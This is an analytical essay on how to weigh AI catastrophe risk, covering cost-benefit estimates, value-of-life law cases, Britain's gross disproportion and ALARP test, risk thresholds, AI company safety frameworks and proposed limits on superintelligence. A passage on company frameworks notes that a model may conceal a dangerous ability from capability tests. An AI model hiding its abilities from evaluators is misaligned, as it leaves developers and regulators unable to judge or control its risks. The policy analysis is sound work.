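They estimate that about 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, would go to Americans already alive, so the package would pass a cost-benefit test even if it counted only the benefits to them. Under assumptions they consider more realistic (a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate), the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

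The argument's weak point is its estimate that the package would cut the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend this figure by imagining a large set of worlds that differ in everything we are uncertain about, and judging that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand. This is a judgement, but it leaves some room for error. On their cautious figures, the package would break even with a reduction of 0.062 points, or about 1 in 1,600.

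Shulman and Thornley would spend very little of the money on AI, allowing up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance and using most of the rest for pandemics. Their case for pandemic spending doesn't require guessing about unprecedented disasters, because outbreaks as damaging as COVID-19, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, happen about once a century. Lowering the annual chance of another by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic measures would cost. There is no comparable record of AI disasters, so the case for AI spending depends much more on expert opinion.

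### The cost of delaying AI

Jones models how much to spend on making AI safer, assuming that AI arrives regardless. Delaying AI has a different kind of downside, because people may die who would have lived if AI had produced cures sooner.

By a rough calculation, the case for delaying advanced AI to make it safer depends heavily on the size of AI's benefits. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, a one-year delay would result in 6 million deaths that AI would have prevented. The delay would break even if it lowered the chance of AI killing all eight billion people by 0.075 percentage points, or by 0.75 points if AI would prevent every death.

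The balance shifts further towards speed if AI also greatly extends the lives it saves. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of people who already exist, and compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Suppose a person has 40 years left and could expect 1,400 if superintelligence went well. Going ahead would raise their life expectancy even if the chance of dying were 97%. Bostrom still finds that high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting after he accounts for factors such as discounting and safety progress. He adds that in many cases the best plan is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment (abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution, *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, 2026).

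Growiec and Prettner come to almost the opposite conclusion. They find that society should accept a risk of at most 0.28% if the danger is a single moment at which AI either takes over and kills everyone or doesn't. An earlier model by Jones, in which large risks can be worth taking if AI lowers death rates, helps explain how such answers can differ so much. Extra income matters less the richer someone is, so it can't justify much risk of death, whereas extra years of life don't lose their value in the same way. Someone who expects AI to bring mainly economic growth should therefore be far more cautious than someone who expects it to bring very long lives.

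The safety gained from a delay is just as uncertain. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a period of rapid AI progress and estimates the value of a one-month pause at different points. A pause at the start multiplies the chance of avoiding catastrophe by about 1.12. Later pauses achieve less, and a pause that starts after about 16 months increases the danger, because the existing model is by then dangerous to keep running and there is little future risk left for new safety research to prevent. If developers use the pause to move computing power into safety research, the first month lowers the risk about twice as much. A cost-benefit analysis of a delay therefore has to specify when it happens, how long it lasts, and what researchers do in the meantime.

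Bostrom's result also depends on leaving out future generations. In an online discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, he wrote that the paper takes this view only to see what follows from it, and that he wouldn't argue it is correct. If later generations count, a delay of a few years would do them little harm compared with extinction, which would prevent them from existing at all.

### Pricing lives

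Many people object to putting a price on life at all. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors (GM) to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages over a fuel-tank fire that severely burned a car's passengers. The victims' lawyers said that moving the tank would have cost $8.59 per vehicle. A GM memo had valued the deaths from such fires at $2.20 per new vehicle. One juror told reporters, "We're just like numbers, I feel, to them."

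Viscusi thinks GM's mistake was to put too low a value on preventing a death. The company used about $200,000 per death, based on what courts had awarded to bereaved families. Those awards compensate for losses such as a victim's earnings, and are much lower than what people will pay to reduce their own risk of dying. Economists were using $7 million around the time of the trial. With that figure, the benefit of moving the tank would have been $77 per vehicle, or nine times the cost, so a proper CBA would have supported the change.

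The value of a statistical life is a price only for small reductions in risk, so it doesn't imply that anyone may kill a particular person for $10 million. A company that refuses to set a price still has to decide when to stop adding safety features, and that decision implies a price.

Jurors don't seem to find this persuasive. Viscusi gave 489 people who were eligible for jury service a written account of a fatal car accident. The manufacturer could have prevented ten expected deaths by changing the electrical system, at a cost of $4 million per life, but had decided against it. Different groups read different accounts of how it had decided:

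- When the company had done no analysis, 85% of respondents wanted to impose punitive damages, and the median award was $1 million.
- When it had done a CBA at $800,000 per life, about as many wanted to punish it, but the median award rose to $3.5 million.
- When it had used $3 million per life, the figure that the government's own road safety agency used at the time, the median award rose to $10 million.

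The company that valued life most highly therefore received the heaviest punishment. Viscusi suspects that respondents started from the company's figure and felt they had to exceed it to send a message. In a follow-up study, the company explained that its analyses had led to other safety improvements and that the money could save more lives elsewhere. The share who wanted to punish it fell to 76%, and the median award fell to $1 million, the same as for a company that had done no analysis.

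These were survey answers, and a real jury would deliberate and hear from both sides' lawyers. Judges may also behave differently. Viscusi found in *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts* that a sample of state judges made fewer errors about risk than the jury-eligible respondents. But at least one other real verdict besides GM's fits the pattern. In *Corporate risk analysis*, Viscusi describes a $250 million punitive award against Chrysler over the death of a six-year-old boy. The jury in that case heard that a safer door latch would have cost 50 cents per vehicle plus $100,000 for tooling.

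A company that expects such treatment has a reason not to do the analysis, or at least not to write it down. GM recalled millions of cars in 2014 over faulty ignition switches that had caused at least 13 deaths. Its 315-page report on the failure mentions no safety study of the switch, and Viscusi attributes this partly to the earlier verdicts. The link is plausible, but GM had many other reasons to avoid discussing defects.

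AI developers could face the same problem. Kierans and colleagues expect thorough safety records to reduce a developer's liability, but a record showing that the developer rejected a safeguard because it cost more than the value of the lives it would save could increase it. Viscusi proposes a legal safe harbour for companies that use the government's method and value of a statistical life. If a safety measure failed the cost-benefit test, the company could use the analysis in its defence, but the victims' lawyers couldn't use it against the company. A company that ignored an analysis that supported a measure would get no protection.

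### Who bears the risk

A standard CBA counts a dollar the same whoever gains or loses it. If an AI model earns its developer and users $10 billion and imposes $4 billion of expected harm on strangers, the model passes with a net benefit of $6 billion. The developer and users could fully compensate the strangers and still keep $6 billion, but the test doesn't require them to.

The 2023 version of Circular A-4 invited agencies to give more weight to gains and losses among poorer people. *Distributional weighting in benefit-cost analysis is practical and effective* argues that many agencies could do so. Cordes objects that economists disagree about the weights, and that a single weighted total hides whether a rule is efficient, fair or both. Cordes would rather have agencies publish the unweighted total alongside a breakdown of who gains and who loses, and leave the weighing to elected politicians.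 For AI, this would at least make it obvious when a developer's customers receive most of the benefit and everyone else carries most of the risk. HM Treasury goes a little further by saying that the distribution of effects should be acceptable and treating involuntary exposure to a risk as a reason for government to intervene.

Averages also don't show how deaths are distributed. If expected life-years justify a 97% chance of everyone dying in return for 1,400-year lives if all goes well, they equally justify a plan that would certainly kill 97% of people so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second plan monstrous. A defender of the calculation can answer that everyone shares the risk equally in the first plan, but that is an argument from fairness, which expected life-years don't measure.

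### Future people and extinction

Discounting looks unfair to future people for a similar reason. At 7% a year, one death today counts as much as about 870 deaths a century from now. Economists reply that resources invested today can grow, so a society that spends them on a small distant benefit may leave its descendants worse off. Critics can accept this as a reason to discount money while denying that a later death is less bad. Uncertainty about the right rate can justify lower rates for more distant effects, although Cordes warns that the resulting rates depend heavily on the assumptions behind them.

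The choice of discount rate matters much less for a disaster in the next decade. Shulman and Thornley's $1.27 trillion benefit is worth $646 billion at 7% and about $1.04 trillion at 2%, both more than the $400 billion cost.

Extinction is harder for CBA to handle, because the usual method values it as eight billion separate deaths. The value of a statistical life comes from wage data on people's choices about risks of around 1 in 10,000. Someone who accepts such a risk for $910 wouldn't accept certain death for $9.1 million, and Jones's 1% risk is already a hundred times larger than the risks in the data. His model partly addresses this problem by making each further dollar of lost consumption more painful, so people never spend more than they have. That doesn't establish that $10 million is the right starting value for a danger everyone faces together.

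Counting extinction as a number of separate deaths also leaves out other losses, including every later generation and everything that earlier generations had built and hoped to pass on. One response is to add a value for future people, as Jones does in the case that raises the best spending to 29.5% of GDP. But the total depends on how many future people are counted, and a large enough number would justify almost any sacrifice today. For catastrophic risks, Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who usually favours CBA, asks only that regulators use the cheapest way of achieving their aim, according to *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*. Regulators then don't have to price extinction, but they still have to decide how much safety to aim for.

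Shulman and Thornley think voters would reject a policy that imposed extreme costs on them for the sake of distant generations. They want governments to fund every measure against catastrophe that passes an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, and then to fund extra protection, such as refuges from which survivors could rebuild civilisation, as far as people alive today are willing to pay for it.

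## The gross disproportion test and how it works

Under cost-benefit analysis, a company can stop adding safety measures when the next one would cost more than it is worth. British safety law makes the company continue until the next measure would cost far more than it is worth. This gross disproportion test comes from a 1949 judgment about a miner's death, and the Health and Safety Executive still applies it to workplaces from building sites to chemical plants.

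### Edwards v National Coal Board

Joseph Edwards, a timberman at Marine Colliery, was walking along an underground road when part of its side wall fell and killed him. The wall had a hidden defect, a slippery surface left by a fossilised tree. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to make the roof and sides of every such road secure. An owner who failed to do so could escape liability only by proving that preventing the failure was not "reasonably practicable".

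The National Coal Board, which ran the mine, argued that the wall had seemed strong, and that if this road needed supports, so did every road in every mine, which would cost too much. The Court of Appeal rejected this defence. According to CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), more than half of the existing roads already had artificial supports, and the board's officials had never considered whether it was reasonably practicable to support this one. Supports might have cost too much, but the board had no evidence that they would.

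Lord Justice Asquith said the owner should have weighed the risk against the "sacrifice", meaning the money, time or trouble needed to avert the risk. The owner has a defence only if there is "gross disproportion" between the two, "the risk being insignificant in relation to the sacrifice". The owner must make this comparison before any accident, so a court weighs the cost of the supports against the chance of a rock fall as it stood beforehand, not against the death that followed.

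*Walsh v CP Hart & Sons Ltd* (Spencer, 2020), a High Court judgment, traces the test to a 1938 case. An engineer had taken the guard off a machine for a few minutes to check a repair, and a passing workman slipped and caught his hand in the gears. The danger was brief, and Lord Atkin found the time, trouble and expense of any other protection "so disproportionate" that the owner's defence succeeded in the House of Lords.

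An owner can also win on facts close to those of Edwards. In Marshall v Gotham (1954), which the UK Supreme Court has since summarised, a miner died in a roof fall caused by a rare geological fault that nobody could have detected. Lord Reid accepted that propping every roof wasn't reasonably practicable, because the danger was very rare, the props would have been expensive and would have given far from complete protection, and they might have made miners feel safer than they were.

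### The burden of proof

In an ordinary negligence claim, the injured person has to show which precautions the employer should have taken. Where a statute requires safety "so far as is reasonably practicable", the employer has to show that a precaution was not reasonably practicable. Lord Dyson, one of the Supreme Court judges in a 2011 case, thought few cases of this kind would be decided by this difference. The difference matters most when nobody has done the analysis, as in Edwards, because the side with the burden of proof then loses.

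That would often be the case with a new AI safeguard. A developer with this kind of duty couldn't justify omitting a monitoring system by saying that nobody knew how much it would help.

### The procedure

HSE publishes the guidance that its inspectors use to judge whether a company has met the ALARP standard. In outline, an assessment goes through five steps:

1. Rule out intolerable risk. If the risk is above this level, the company must reduce it or stop the activity, and no CBA can justify carrying on.
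2. Apply relevant good practice. This comes from official codes, HSE guidance, recognised standards and suitable industry practice, and it is the minimum.
3. List further measures. If good practice doesn't exist, is out of date or doesn't cover the whole risk, the company must look for everything else it could do.
4. Compare the cost of each measure with its benefit.
5. Adopt the measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

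Most assessments end at the second step. A company that follows relevant good practice doesn't need its own calculation because, as HSE explains, the people who established the practice have already considered risk and cost. But an industry-wide practice isn't necessarily good practice, and HSE expects companies to keep good practice under review as technology improves. Frontier AI developers have had little time to establish good practice, so they would reach the third step much sooner than a factory owner.

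When several options pass the test, the company must choose the one that leaves the least risk. HSE can't accept a less protective option just because it is significantly cheaper. Suppose a risk has an expected harm of £2 million. A basic monitoring system would remove 80% of it for £1 million, and a better system would remove 90% for £3 million. Under CBA, the company would choose the basic system, which has a net benefit of £600,000, because the better one costs £1.2 million more than it is worth. Under ALARP with a disproportion factor (DF) of 3, the company would have to choose the better system, because its £3 million cost is only 1.7 times its £1.8 million benefit.

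This result depends on the starting point. HSE compares each option with the present situation, so it does not separately assess the step from the basic system to the better one. That step costs £2 million for an extra benefit of only £200,000, a ratio of 10. For a new installation, HSE starts instead from an option already known to be reasonably practicable, such as existing good practice. If that option were the basic system, the company could refuse the better one.

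The procedure is also better at making an activity safer than at stopping it. HSE says it couldn't reject a design if the business had no other way to achieve its essential purpose, although it expects such cases to be rare. An AI developer might similarly argue that customers want its model for its skill at finding software flaws, so removing that skill would mean selling a different product. If a regulator accepted that argument, the developer would still have to add safeguards around the model, but only the limit on intolerable risk could keep the model off the market.

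### Risk regions and disproportion factors

HSE divides risks into three regions, and the DF varies between them. The figures below come from *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, an HSE document on hazardous installations such as chemical plants.

| Region | What the company must do | DF |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable, or intolerable | Reduce the risk or stop, whatever the cost | Not applicable |
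| Tolerable if ALARP | Adopt every measure whose cost is not grossly disproportionate | At least 10 at the top, falling to at least 1 or 2 at the bottom |
| Broadly acceptable | Keep good practice in place; HSE rarely looks for more | Close to the bottom of the range above |

Between the top and bottom of the middle region, inspectors use professional judgement. They consider both individual risk, which is the danger to the people most exposed, and societal risk, which is the danger of many people dying at once. If a measure is reasonably practicable on either basis, the company must adopt it. Buhl and colleagues' illustrative limit for AI would apply to societal risk, because it concerns events with 1,000 or more deaths.

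Inspectors calculate a measure's ratio by dividing its cost per death prevented by the value of preventing one death. A measure that costs £6 million and prevents two expected deaths costs £3 million per death prevented. The guidance values preventing a death at roughly £1 million, so the ratio is 3. The company would have to adopt this measure if the risk were near the intolerable boundary, but might be able to refuse it if the risk were near the broadly acceptable one. Even there, a ratio of 2 may not justify refusal, because the estimates are too rough to distinguish it from 1.

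British nuclear regulators took their starting point from evidence that HSE gave to the Sizewell B power station inquiry. HSE dates this evidence to 1987 and reports that it proposed a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers. For risks to the public, it proposed a factor of 2 for low risks and 10 for high ones.

All of these are rules of thumb, and HSE expects each company to justify the factor it uses, perhaps by looking at what others have done about similar hazards. HSE's documents leave some doubt about the top of the scale. The guidance on hazardous installations gives 10 as a minimum at the boundary with intolerable risk, while the chemical plant example treats a factor above 10 as unlikely.

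### What the company may count

The company can count only its own costs, and only those it needs to incur. These can include installation, training, maintenance and lost production. The company can't reject a measure as too expensive by pricing a more elaborate version than it needs. If fitting the measure requires a shutdown, HSE expects the company to consider doing the work during planned maintenance.

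The company also can't use its finances as a reason to reject a safeguard. HSE ignores a company's size and finances so that every company faces the same standard. An AI start-up would therefore have to meet the same test as a company worth a trillion dollars, even if the cost of a safeguard made its product unprofitable.

Leaving out other people's costs matters most when a company delays an AI model, because patients may have to wait longer for a medical discovery. HSE sometimes counts harm that a safety measure causes. If a factory protects its workers by pumping fumes outside, it must subtract the extra risk to its neighbours from the benefit to its workers. But this rule covers risks moved from one group to another, not the loss of a useful product.

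Money the measure saves reduces its cost instead of adding to its safety benefit. This can change whether a company must adopt the measure, because the DF multiplies only the benefit. Suppose a measure costs £100,000, saves the company £40,000 in repairs and prevents £15,000 of harm to people. The net cost is £60,000, or four times the benefit, so the company can refuse the measure if the DF is 3. If the company had counted the repairs as a safety benefit, the ratio would have been £100,000 to £55,000, or about 1.8, and it would have had to adopt the measure.

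HSE's discount rates also favour safeguards, because they reduce future benefits less than future costs. HSE says companies should discount health and safety benefits by no more than 1.5% a year and costs by no less than 3.5% (both are 2003 figures). To get 1.5%, HSE takes the Treasury's general rate of 3.5% and subtracts about 2%, the expected annual growth in incomes, because people value safety more as they get richer. At these rates, a £1,000 benefit in 20 years is worth £742 today, while a £1,000 cost in the same year is worth £503.

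HSE says that a cost-benefit analysis isn't an ALARP case by itself and can't excuse a breach of a specific legal duty or evidently poor engineering. A company also can't use one to avoid relevant good practice unless its alternative is clearly at least as effective.

### The chemical plant example

In HSE's chemical plant example, eliminating the risk of an explosion is worth £9,283, so a disproportion factor of 10 sets the spending limit at about £93,000. The owner might therefore have to adopt a £60,000 measure, even though it costs more than six times its benefit. The owner would have to justify using a lower factor.

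Small changes to the example move the limit considerably:

| Assumption | Benefit | Most the owner might have to spend at a DF of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| HSE's figures | £9,283 | £93,000 |
| The measure only halves the risk | £4,642 | £46,000 |
| The owner discounts benefits at 1.5% a year | £7,700 | £77,000 |
| An explosion is three times as likely | £27,849 | £278,000 |

The last row matters because HSE usually expects a sensitivity analysis before it accepts that a measure costs too much. If the measure cost £150,000, it would cost about 16 times the benefit, well above the DF of 10. But if the inputs could be wrong by a factor of three, HSE wouldn't find the owner's case for refusing it compelling. The owner would have to show that it had already used cautious figures, or that the cost exceeded about £278,000. HSE's guidance on hazardous installations says that estimates of accident frequency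 can be wrong by a factor of ten or more, and a factor of ten would raise that threshold to about £930,000.

Uncertainty therefore makes it harder for the company to refuse a measure. If the probability of an AI disaster could be wrong by a factor of a thousand, a developer could hardly ever pass this sensitivity test. The guidance has a separate precautionary rule for cases where evidence or a plausible causal explanation suggests that serious harm could occur, but the science is too uncertain for a CBA to rule a measure out with confidence. HSE then expects companies to adopt measures that look reasonable on their face. This simplifies the decision, but it replaces the calculation with an inspector's judgement.

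### Reasons for weighting the test towards safety

HSE's guidance says the weighting helps to make up for imprecise estimates, because a mistake about a large risk can lead to many unexpected deaths. But imprecision alone is a weak reason for the weighting. If the estimates are right on average, the company will sometimes overspend and sometimes underspend, and a multiplier of 10 would make it overspend more often.

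The argument is stronger if estimates of the benefit tend to be too low, and there is good reason to expect this. The company usually does the calculation, and it saves money if the benefit looks small. The calculation can also cover only accidents that someone has thought of. A multiplier partly corrects for both problems.

But the DF rises with the level of risk, not with uncertainty, although HSE notes that the greatest uncertainties are generally about unlikely but severe events. An AI disaster that looks very improbable could get a low factor even when its estimated probability is little more than a guess. HSE also asks for cautious inputs, so a company that has allowed for uncertainty in its figures allows for it again when it applies the DF.

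Another argument is that people deserve more protection from risks that others impose on them. Workers can ask for higher pay or leave, whereas a plant's neighbours may get nothing in return for the danger. The Sizewell figures only partly fit this argument, because the factor for the public is 10 for high risks but 2 for low ones, compared with 3 for workers.

An economist could reply that the neighbours would do better with compensation. If the chemical plant's owner paid them £50,000 instead of spending £93,000 on a measure worth £9,283 to them, both sides would gain. But an owner who avoids the expense usually keeps the money, and nobody could negotiate a payment with everyone exposed to a dangerous AI model.

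A better version of this argument is about how risk is shared. A 1 in 10,000 chance of death for one neighbour produces the same number of expected deaths as a 1 in a million chance for each of 100 people. CBA treats the two cases alike, while a DF that rises with individual risk gives more protection to the single neighbour. This is a reasonable way to prevent a few people from bearing most of the risk. The argument is weaker support for a high DF for an AI catastrophe, because that could threaten everyone more or less equally.

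HSE also says that society is more averse to one accident that kills ten people than to ten accidents that kill one person each. It thinks every judgement about gross disproportion should reflect this, although no court has said whether companies must consider such concerns. Acting on this aversion can lead to more deaths. At £1.3 million a life, a company might have to spend £12 million to prevent one expected death in a major explosion, a ratio of about 9. Another company could refuse to spend £5 million to prevent one worker's death in a fall, because the ratio of nearly 4 is above the limit of 3 for workers. Spending the £12 million on preventing falls would save more than twice as many lives.

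A disaster can do harm beyond the deaths it causes. HSE mentions the loss of public trust in companies and regulators, and an AI catastrophe might also destroy the institutions people need to recover. An analyst could include these harms directly when estimating the benefit of preventing the disaster. Using a factor of 10 to allow for them would be arbitrary, and in a very large catastrophe they might be far more than ten times as bad as the deaths.

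### Objections to the test

The most practical objection is that companies can't tell in advance how much they have to spend. No court has fixed the DF or said authoritatively what should determine it. For the chemical plant, using a factor of 2 instead of 10 would lower the limit to about £19,000. A company that guesses too low may break the law. Relevant good practice removes much of this uncertainty in established industries, but it would help less with a new AI safeguard.

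Some of the gross disproportion test's conflict with cost-benefit analysis may come from how regulators interpret ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"). In *ALARP*, Jones-Lee and Aven (2011) try to resolve this conflict, and describe the gross disproportion requirement as some regulators' interpretation of the standard. The phrase itself doesn't mention gross disproportion, so a regulator could keep the standard and drop the requirement.

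Alternatively, a regulator could keep the extra spending and express it as a higher value of life. If a measure prevents n expected deaths and each is worth V, the most a company has to spend is DF × n × V. The total is the same whether the factor multiplies the deaths or the value of each one. At HSE's 2003 value of £1,336,800, a DF of 10 is equivalent to CBA with a value of about £13.4 million per death, and a DF of 2 to one of £2.7 million. The higher figure is above the roughly $10 million that American agencies use, so part of the apparent British bias towards safety makes up for a low starting value.

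Critics can fairly say that it would be more honest to publish the higher value for preventing a death. Officials would then have to explain why that value is five times as high at one site as at another, a difference that is easy to overlook when it comes from a varying disproportion factor. ALARP would still differ from cost-benefit analysis in its burden of proof and the role it gives to good practice.

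There is also a legal objection, from the UK Supreme Court's 2011 judgment in Baker v Quantum Clothing. *Case Comment* (Woods, 2011) reports that Mrs Baker worked in a Nottinghamshire factory from 1971 to 1989 and lost some of her hearing through exposure to noise between 85 and 90 decibels. An official code of practice recommended a limit of 90. The Court of Appeal held that the employer should have done more, and that an employer could refuse a precaution only if there was "at least a substantial disproportion" between the burden and the risk. The Supreme Court reversed the decision by three votes to two. Lord Mance called the Court of Appeal's requirement "an unjustified gloss on statutory wording", since the statute requires an employer only to do what is reasonably practicable.

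If even "substantial" adds too much to the statute, "gross" presumably does too. But the remark wasn't necessary to the decision, because Lord Mance had already found that the factory was safe by the standards of its time. Lord Dyson, also in the majority, adopted the two paragraphs before the remark but not the remark itself. Lord Saville agreed with both of them without discussing the point. Lord Kerr, who dissented, would have required gross disproportion. Solicitors Journal's *Factory fit* interprets the judgment as requiring some disproportion, but not gross disproportion.

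A High Court judge, Spencer, considered the question on appeal in 2020. Lee Walsh, a delivery driver's mate, had suffered serious head injuries when he fell about a metre from the back of a van while its tail lift was down. After the accident, his employer introduced a rule that the lift should generally stay up while anyone was working inside. The trial judge relied on Lord Mance, balanced the risk against the inconvenience, and decided that the rule would not have been proportionate before the accident. Spencer held that this was the wrong test. Parklane Plowden's *Walsh v CP Hart & Sons Ltd* quotes the test he applied, which is whether the cost and difficulty of a step "so substantially outweigh the quantum of risk" that it isn't reasonably practicable. Walsh won, although the judge held him half to blame.

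The High Court has therefore kept a strong weighting towards safety in at least one case since Baker, but it can't settle what the Supreme Court left open, whereas Parliament or ministers could. Nail (2025), in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, reports that a government taskforce on nuclear regulation has recommended replacing gross disproportion with a test of what is proportionate, a change Nail's own law firm had lobbied for.

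## Fixed risk limits that cost cannot override

Even the gross disproportion test lets a company refuse a safety measure if its cost is far too high for the amount of risk it removes. Supporters of fixed limits think some risks are too great to impose on other people, however much it costs to reduce them, so cost should matter only once the risk is below the limit.

A fixed risk limit is most appealing when the people in danger aren't the people who benefit. If strangers have a right not to be put in serious danger for someone else's gain, a larger gain doesn't weaken that right. They never agreed to the risk, and nobody could compensate them if they died.

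A right to be protected from risk can't be a right to complete safety, because then nobody could drive a car past a pedestrian. Supporters of fixed limits therefore have to name a level of risk that people must put up with, and justify it.

### Limits in aviation and nuclear power

According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), the probability of a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should be no more than one in a billion per flight-hour in American aviation. This reliability limit applies to failures rather than deaths, and the expected number of failures rises with the hours flown. A fleet that flew 20 million hours a year at exactly this limit would average one such failure every 50 years.

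British nuclear regulators treat a member of the public's risk of death from one plant as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million a year. These thresholds apply to each person's risk, so they don't depend on how many people live nearby. If 10,000 people each faced the higher risk, about one of them would die each year. Regulators in many industries therefore set a separate limit on societal risk, the chance that a single event kills many people.

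Neither kind of limit would work for AI without changes. If people used an AI model for a billion hours a day, a limit of one catastrophe per billion hours would allow about one a day. The nuclear limit of 1 in 10,000 a year would tolerate about a 1% chance of extinction per century, because when a disaster would kill everyone, each person's risk of dying in it equals the chance that it happens. A limit on societal risk, like the one Buhl and colleagues use as an illustration, fits AI better.

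### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

A risk limit, which Koessler and colleagues call a risk threshold, specifies how likely and how severe a harm may be. For example, a developer might not be allowed to raise the annual chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack by more than 0.1 percentage points.

Most AI companies use capability thresholds, which trigger safety measures when a model can do something specific, such as give instructions for acquiring a biological weapon. Capabilities are easier to test than risk, but risk also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, how skilled they are, and how well society can defend itself.

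Some laws rely on a still more indirect measure, the computing power used in training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Koessler and colleagues would use such figures only to select models for closer scrutiny. Caputo (2025) points out in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that AI laws largely assume larger training runs produce more capable models, while companies are turning to other ways of improving capability, such as letting a model reason for longer.

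Koessler and colleagues propose to connect risk to capabilities in three steps:

1. A regulator or company sets a risk threshold. Suppose a model may add at most 1 in 10,000 to the annual chance of a biological attack that kills over 1,000 people.
2. Analysts build a risk model that traces how a capability could lead to that harm. Suppose they expect five groups a year to attempt an attack with the model's help.
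3. The analysts work out which capability would break the risk threshold. With five groups, the limit is reached when the model raises each group's chance of success by 1 in 50,000. A model that raised it by 1 in 500 would be 100 times over the limit, so its safeguards would have to stop 99% of the added risk.

The company would then make most of its decisions by testing for that capability.

Setting the risk threshold in advance makes it harder for a company to decide that a risk is acceptable after seeing the estimate. It also lets the company hold different dangers to one standard. A company that sets capability thresholds separately for each danger may tolerate far more risk from cyberattacks than from biological weapons without noticing. Because a risk threshold doesn't require particular safeguards, companies also have a reason to look for cheaper ones.

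Koessler and colleagues also describe difficulties with fixed limits, mainly that estimates of AI risk are still unreliable. AI has so many uses that no developer can foresee every consequence, so regulators would have to decide which harms count. They might include deaths from an AI-assisted attack but exclude the effects of lost jobs. Setting a limit means deciding how much to value human life and future generations, though companies already make those judgements implicitly whenever they release a model.

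For now, they want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them, because otherwise one bad risk estimate could block a harmless model or approve a dangerous one. A company that exceeded a threshold might have to run deeper tests or notify its board or a regulator, who might be able to veto the release. Thresholds would carry more weight in these decisions as risk estimates improved.

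The proposal is weaker than a limit that cost can't override. A company could find that one of its capability thresholds allows too much risk and still keep it, either because it distrusts the risk estimate or because the capability has large benefits. If benefits can excuse a breach, the risk limit is one consideration among several.

### Company frameworks without numbers

Collman, Rogero and Brewer draw a different lesson from the same uncertainty in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. They wrote the essay for a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which publishes research on the dangers of advanced AI, but the views are their own. They reviewed the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, in versions from December 2023 to March 2025. None of the frameworks stated how much residual risk the company would accept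 or described a process for estimating probabilities.

Collman and colleagues argue that a company using such a framework assumes that any danger the framework leaves out is small enough to ignore. Anthropic, for example, left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because it didn't yet understand that capability well enough, which isn't a good reason in the way that evidence of a risk below some percentage would have been. The same assumption affects capability thresholds, because tests can miss a dangerous ability, especially if the model conceals it, and the company then has no reason to add the safeguards.

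They want developers to publish their estimates of the total risk, the reliability of their safeguards and the residual risk they accept, even if the figures are guesses. They believe superintelligence would most likely end in disaster, but someone who thinks the risk is tiny could make the same request. Publishing a bad guess would expose it to criticism but wouldn't make it reliable enough to enforce a limit. Their own standard is to halt any approach whose estimated risk exceeds its expected benefits, which is closer to cost-benefit analysis than to a fixed limit.

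### Precaution when probabilities are unknown

Maximin is a rule for choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad, without using probabilities. If the worst result of releasing an AI model is extinction and the worst result of a delay is a year without its benefits, maximin favours the delay, even if the chance of extinction is one in a trillion. Applied to everyday choices, the same rule would rule out crossing a road to meet a friend, because the person crossing could be killed.

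The philosopher John Rawls, who used maximin to argue for principles of justice, thought it reasonable only in the unusual case where the chooser has little basis for estimating probabilities, cares little about gains beyond what the safe option guarantees, and finds the worst outcomes of the other options unacceptable. An AI catastrophe meets the third condition, and loss of control over AI arguably meets the first. The second is more doubtful, because a patient with a fatal disease that AI might soon cure would care a great deal about a delay.

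Under Cass Sunstein's narrower anti-catastrophe principle, regulators should take special measures against a catastrophic worst case when they can't reliably estimate its probability. If they can estimate it, they should use the estimate. The principle is reasonable when the threat is more than a bare possibility and the precaution neither costs too much nor creates comparable dangers. Keeping an untested AI system off the internet would easily meet these conditions, while abandoning AI for a century might not. Because an extreme cost can rule out a precaution, the principle supports giving safety heavy weight, but not setting a limit that ignores cost.

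*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* argues that international law already obliges states to regulate AI to reduce the risk of extinction, even while experts disagree about how large that risk is. It bases this duty on the precautionary principle together with the human right to life. Under the precautionary principle, which the article considers a general principle of international law, governments shouldn't use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone action against serious and irreversible harm. The right to life, it argues, requires states to act against threats to life.

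The first premise is open to challenge, and the article acknowledges that the principle's exact legal content is still disputed. The duty would also fall on states, not directly on AI companies. A court that accepted the whole argument would still have to decide how much risk a state may allow.

### Limits on how capable AI may become

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, quotes them as saying they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. In their view, no benefit from superintelligence would justify losing that control.

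AI companies would agree on a series of capability thresholds, and a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. Safeguards alone aren't enough for Altman and Brockman because they think that even a perfectly aligned AI could be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

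Constantin notes that the proposal leaves open where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, and what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in a commentary also called *People must remain in control of the future*, dismisses the proposal as an elaborate way of saying there are no limits. That criticism is fair if companies can loosen the limits whenever they judge their own safeguards to be good enough, but too harsh if an independent body decides when the limits move. The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* describes an earlier essay in which Altman, Brockman and their then colleague Ilya Sutskever wanted the limits set democratically.

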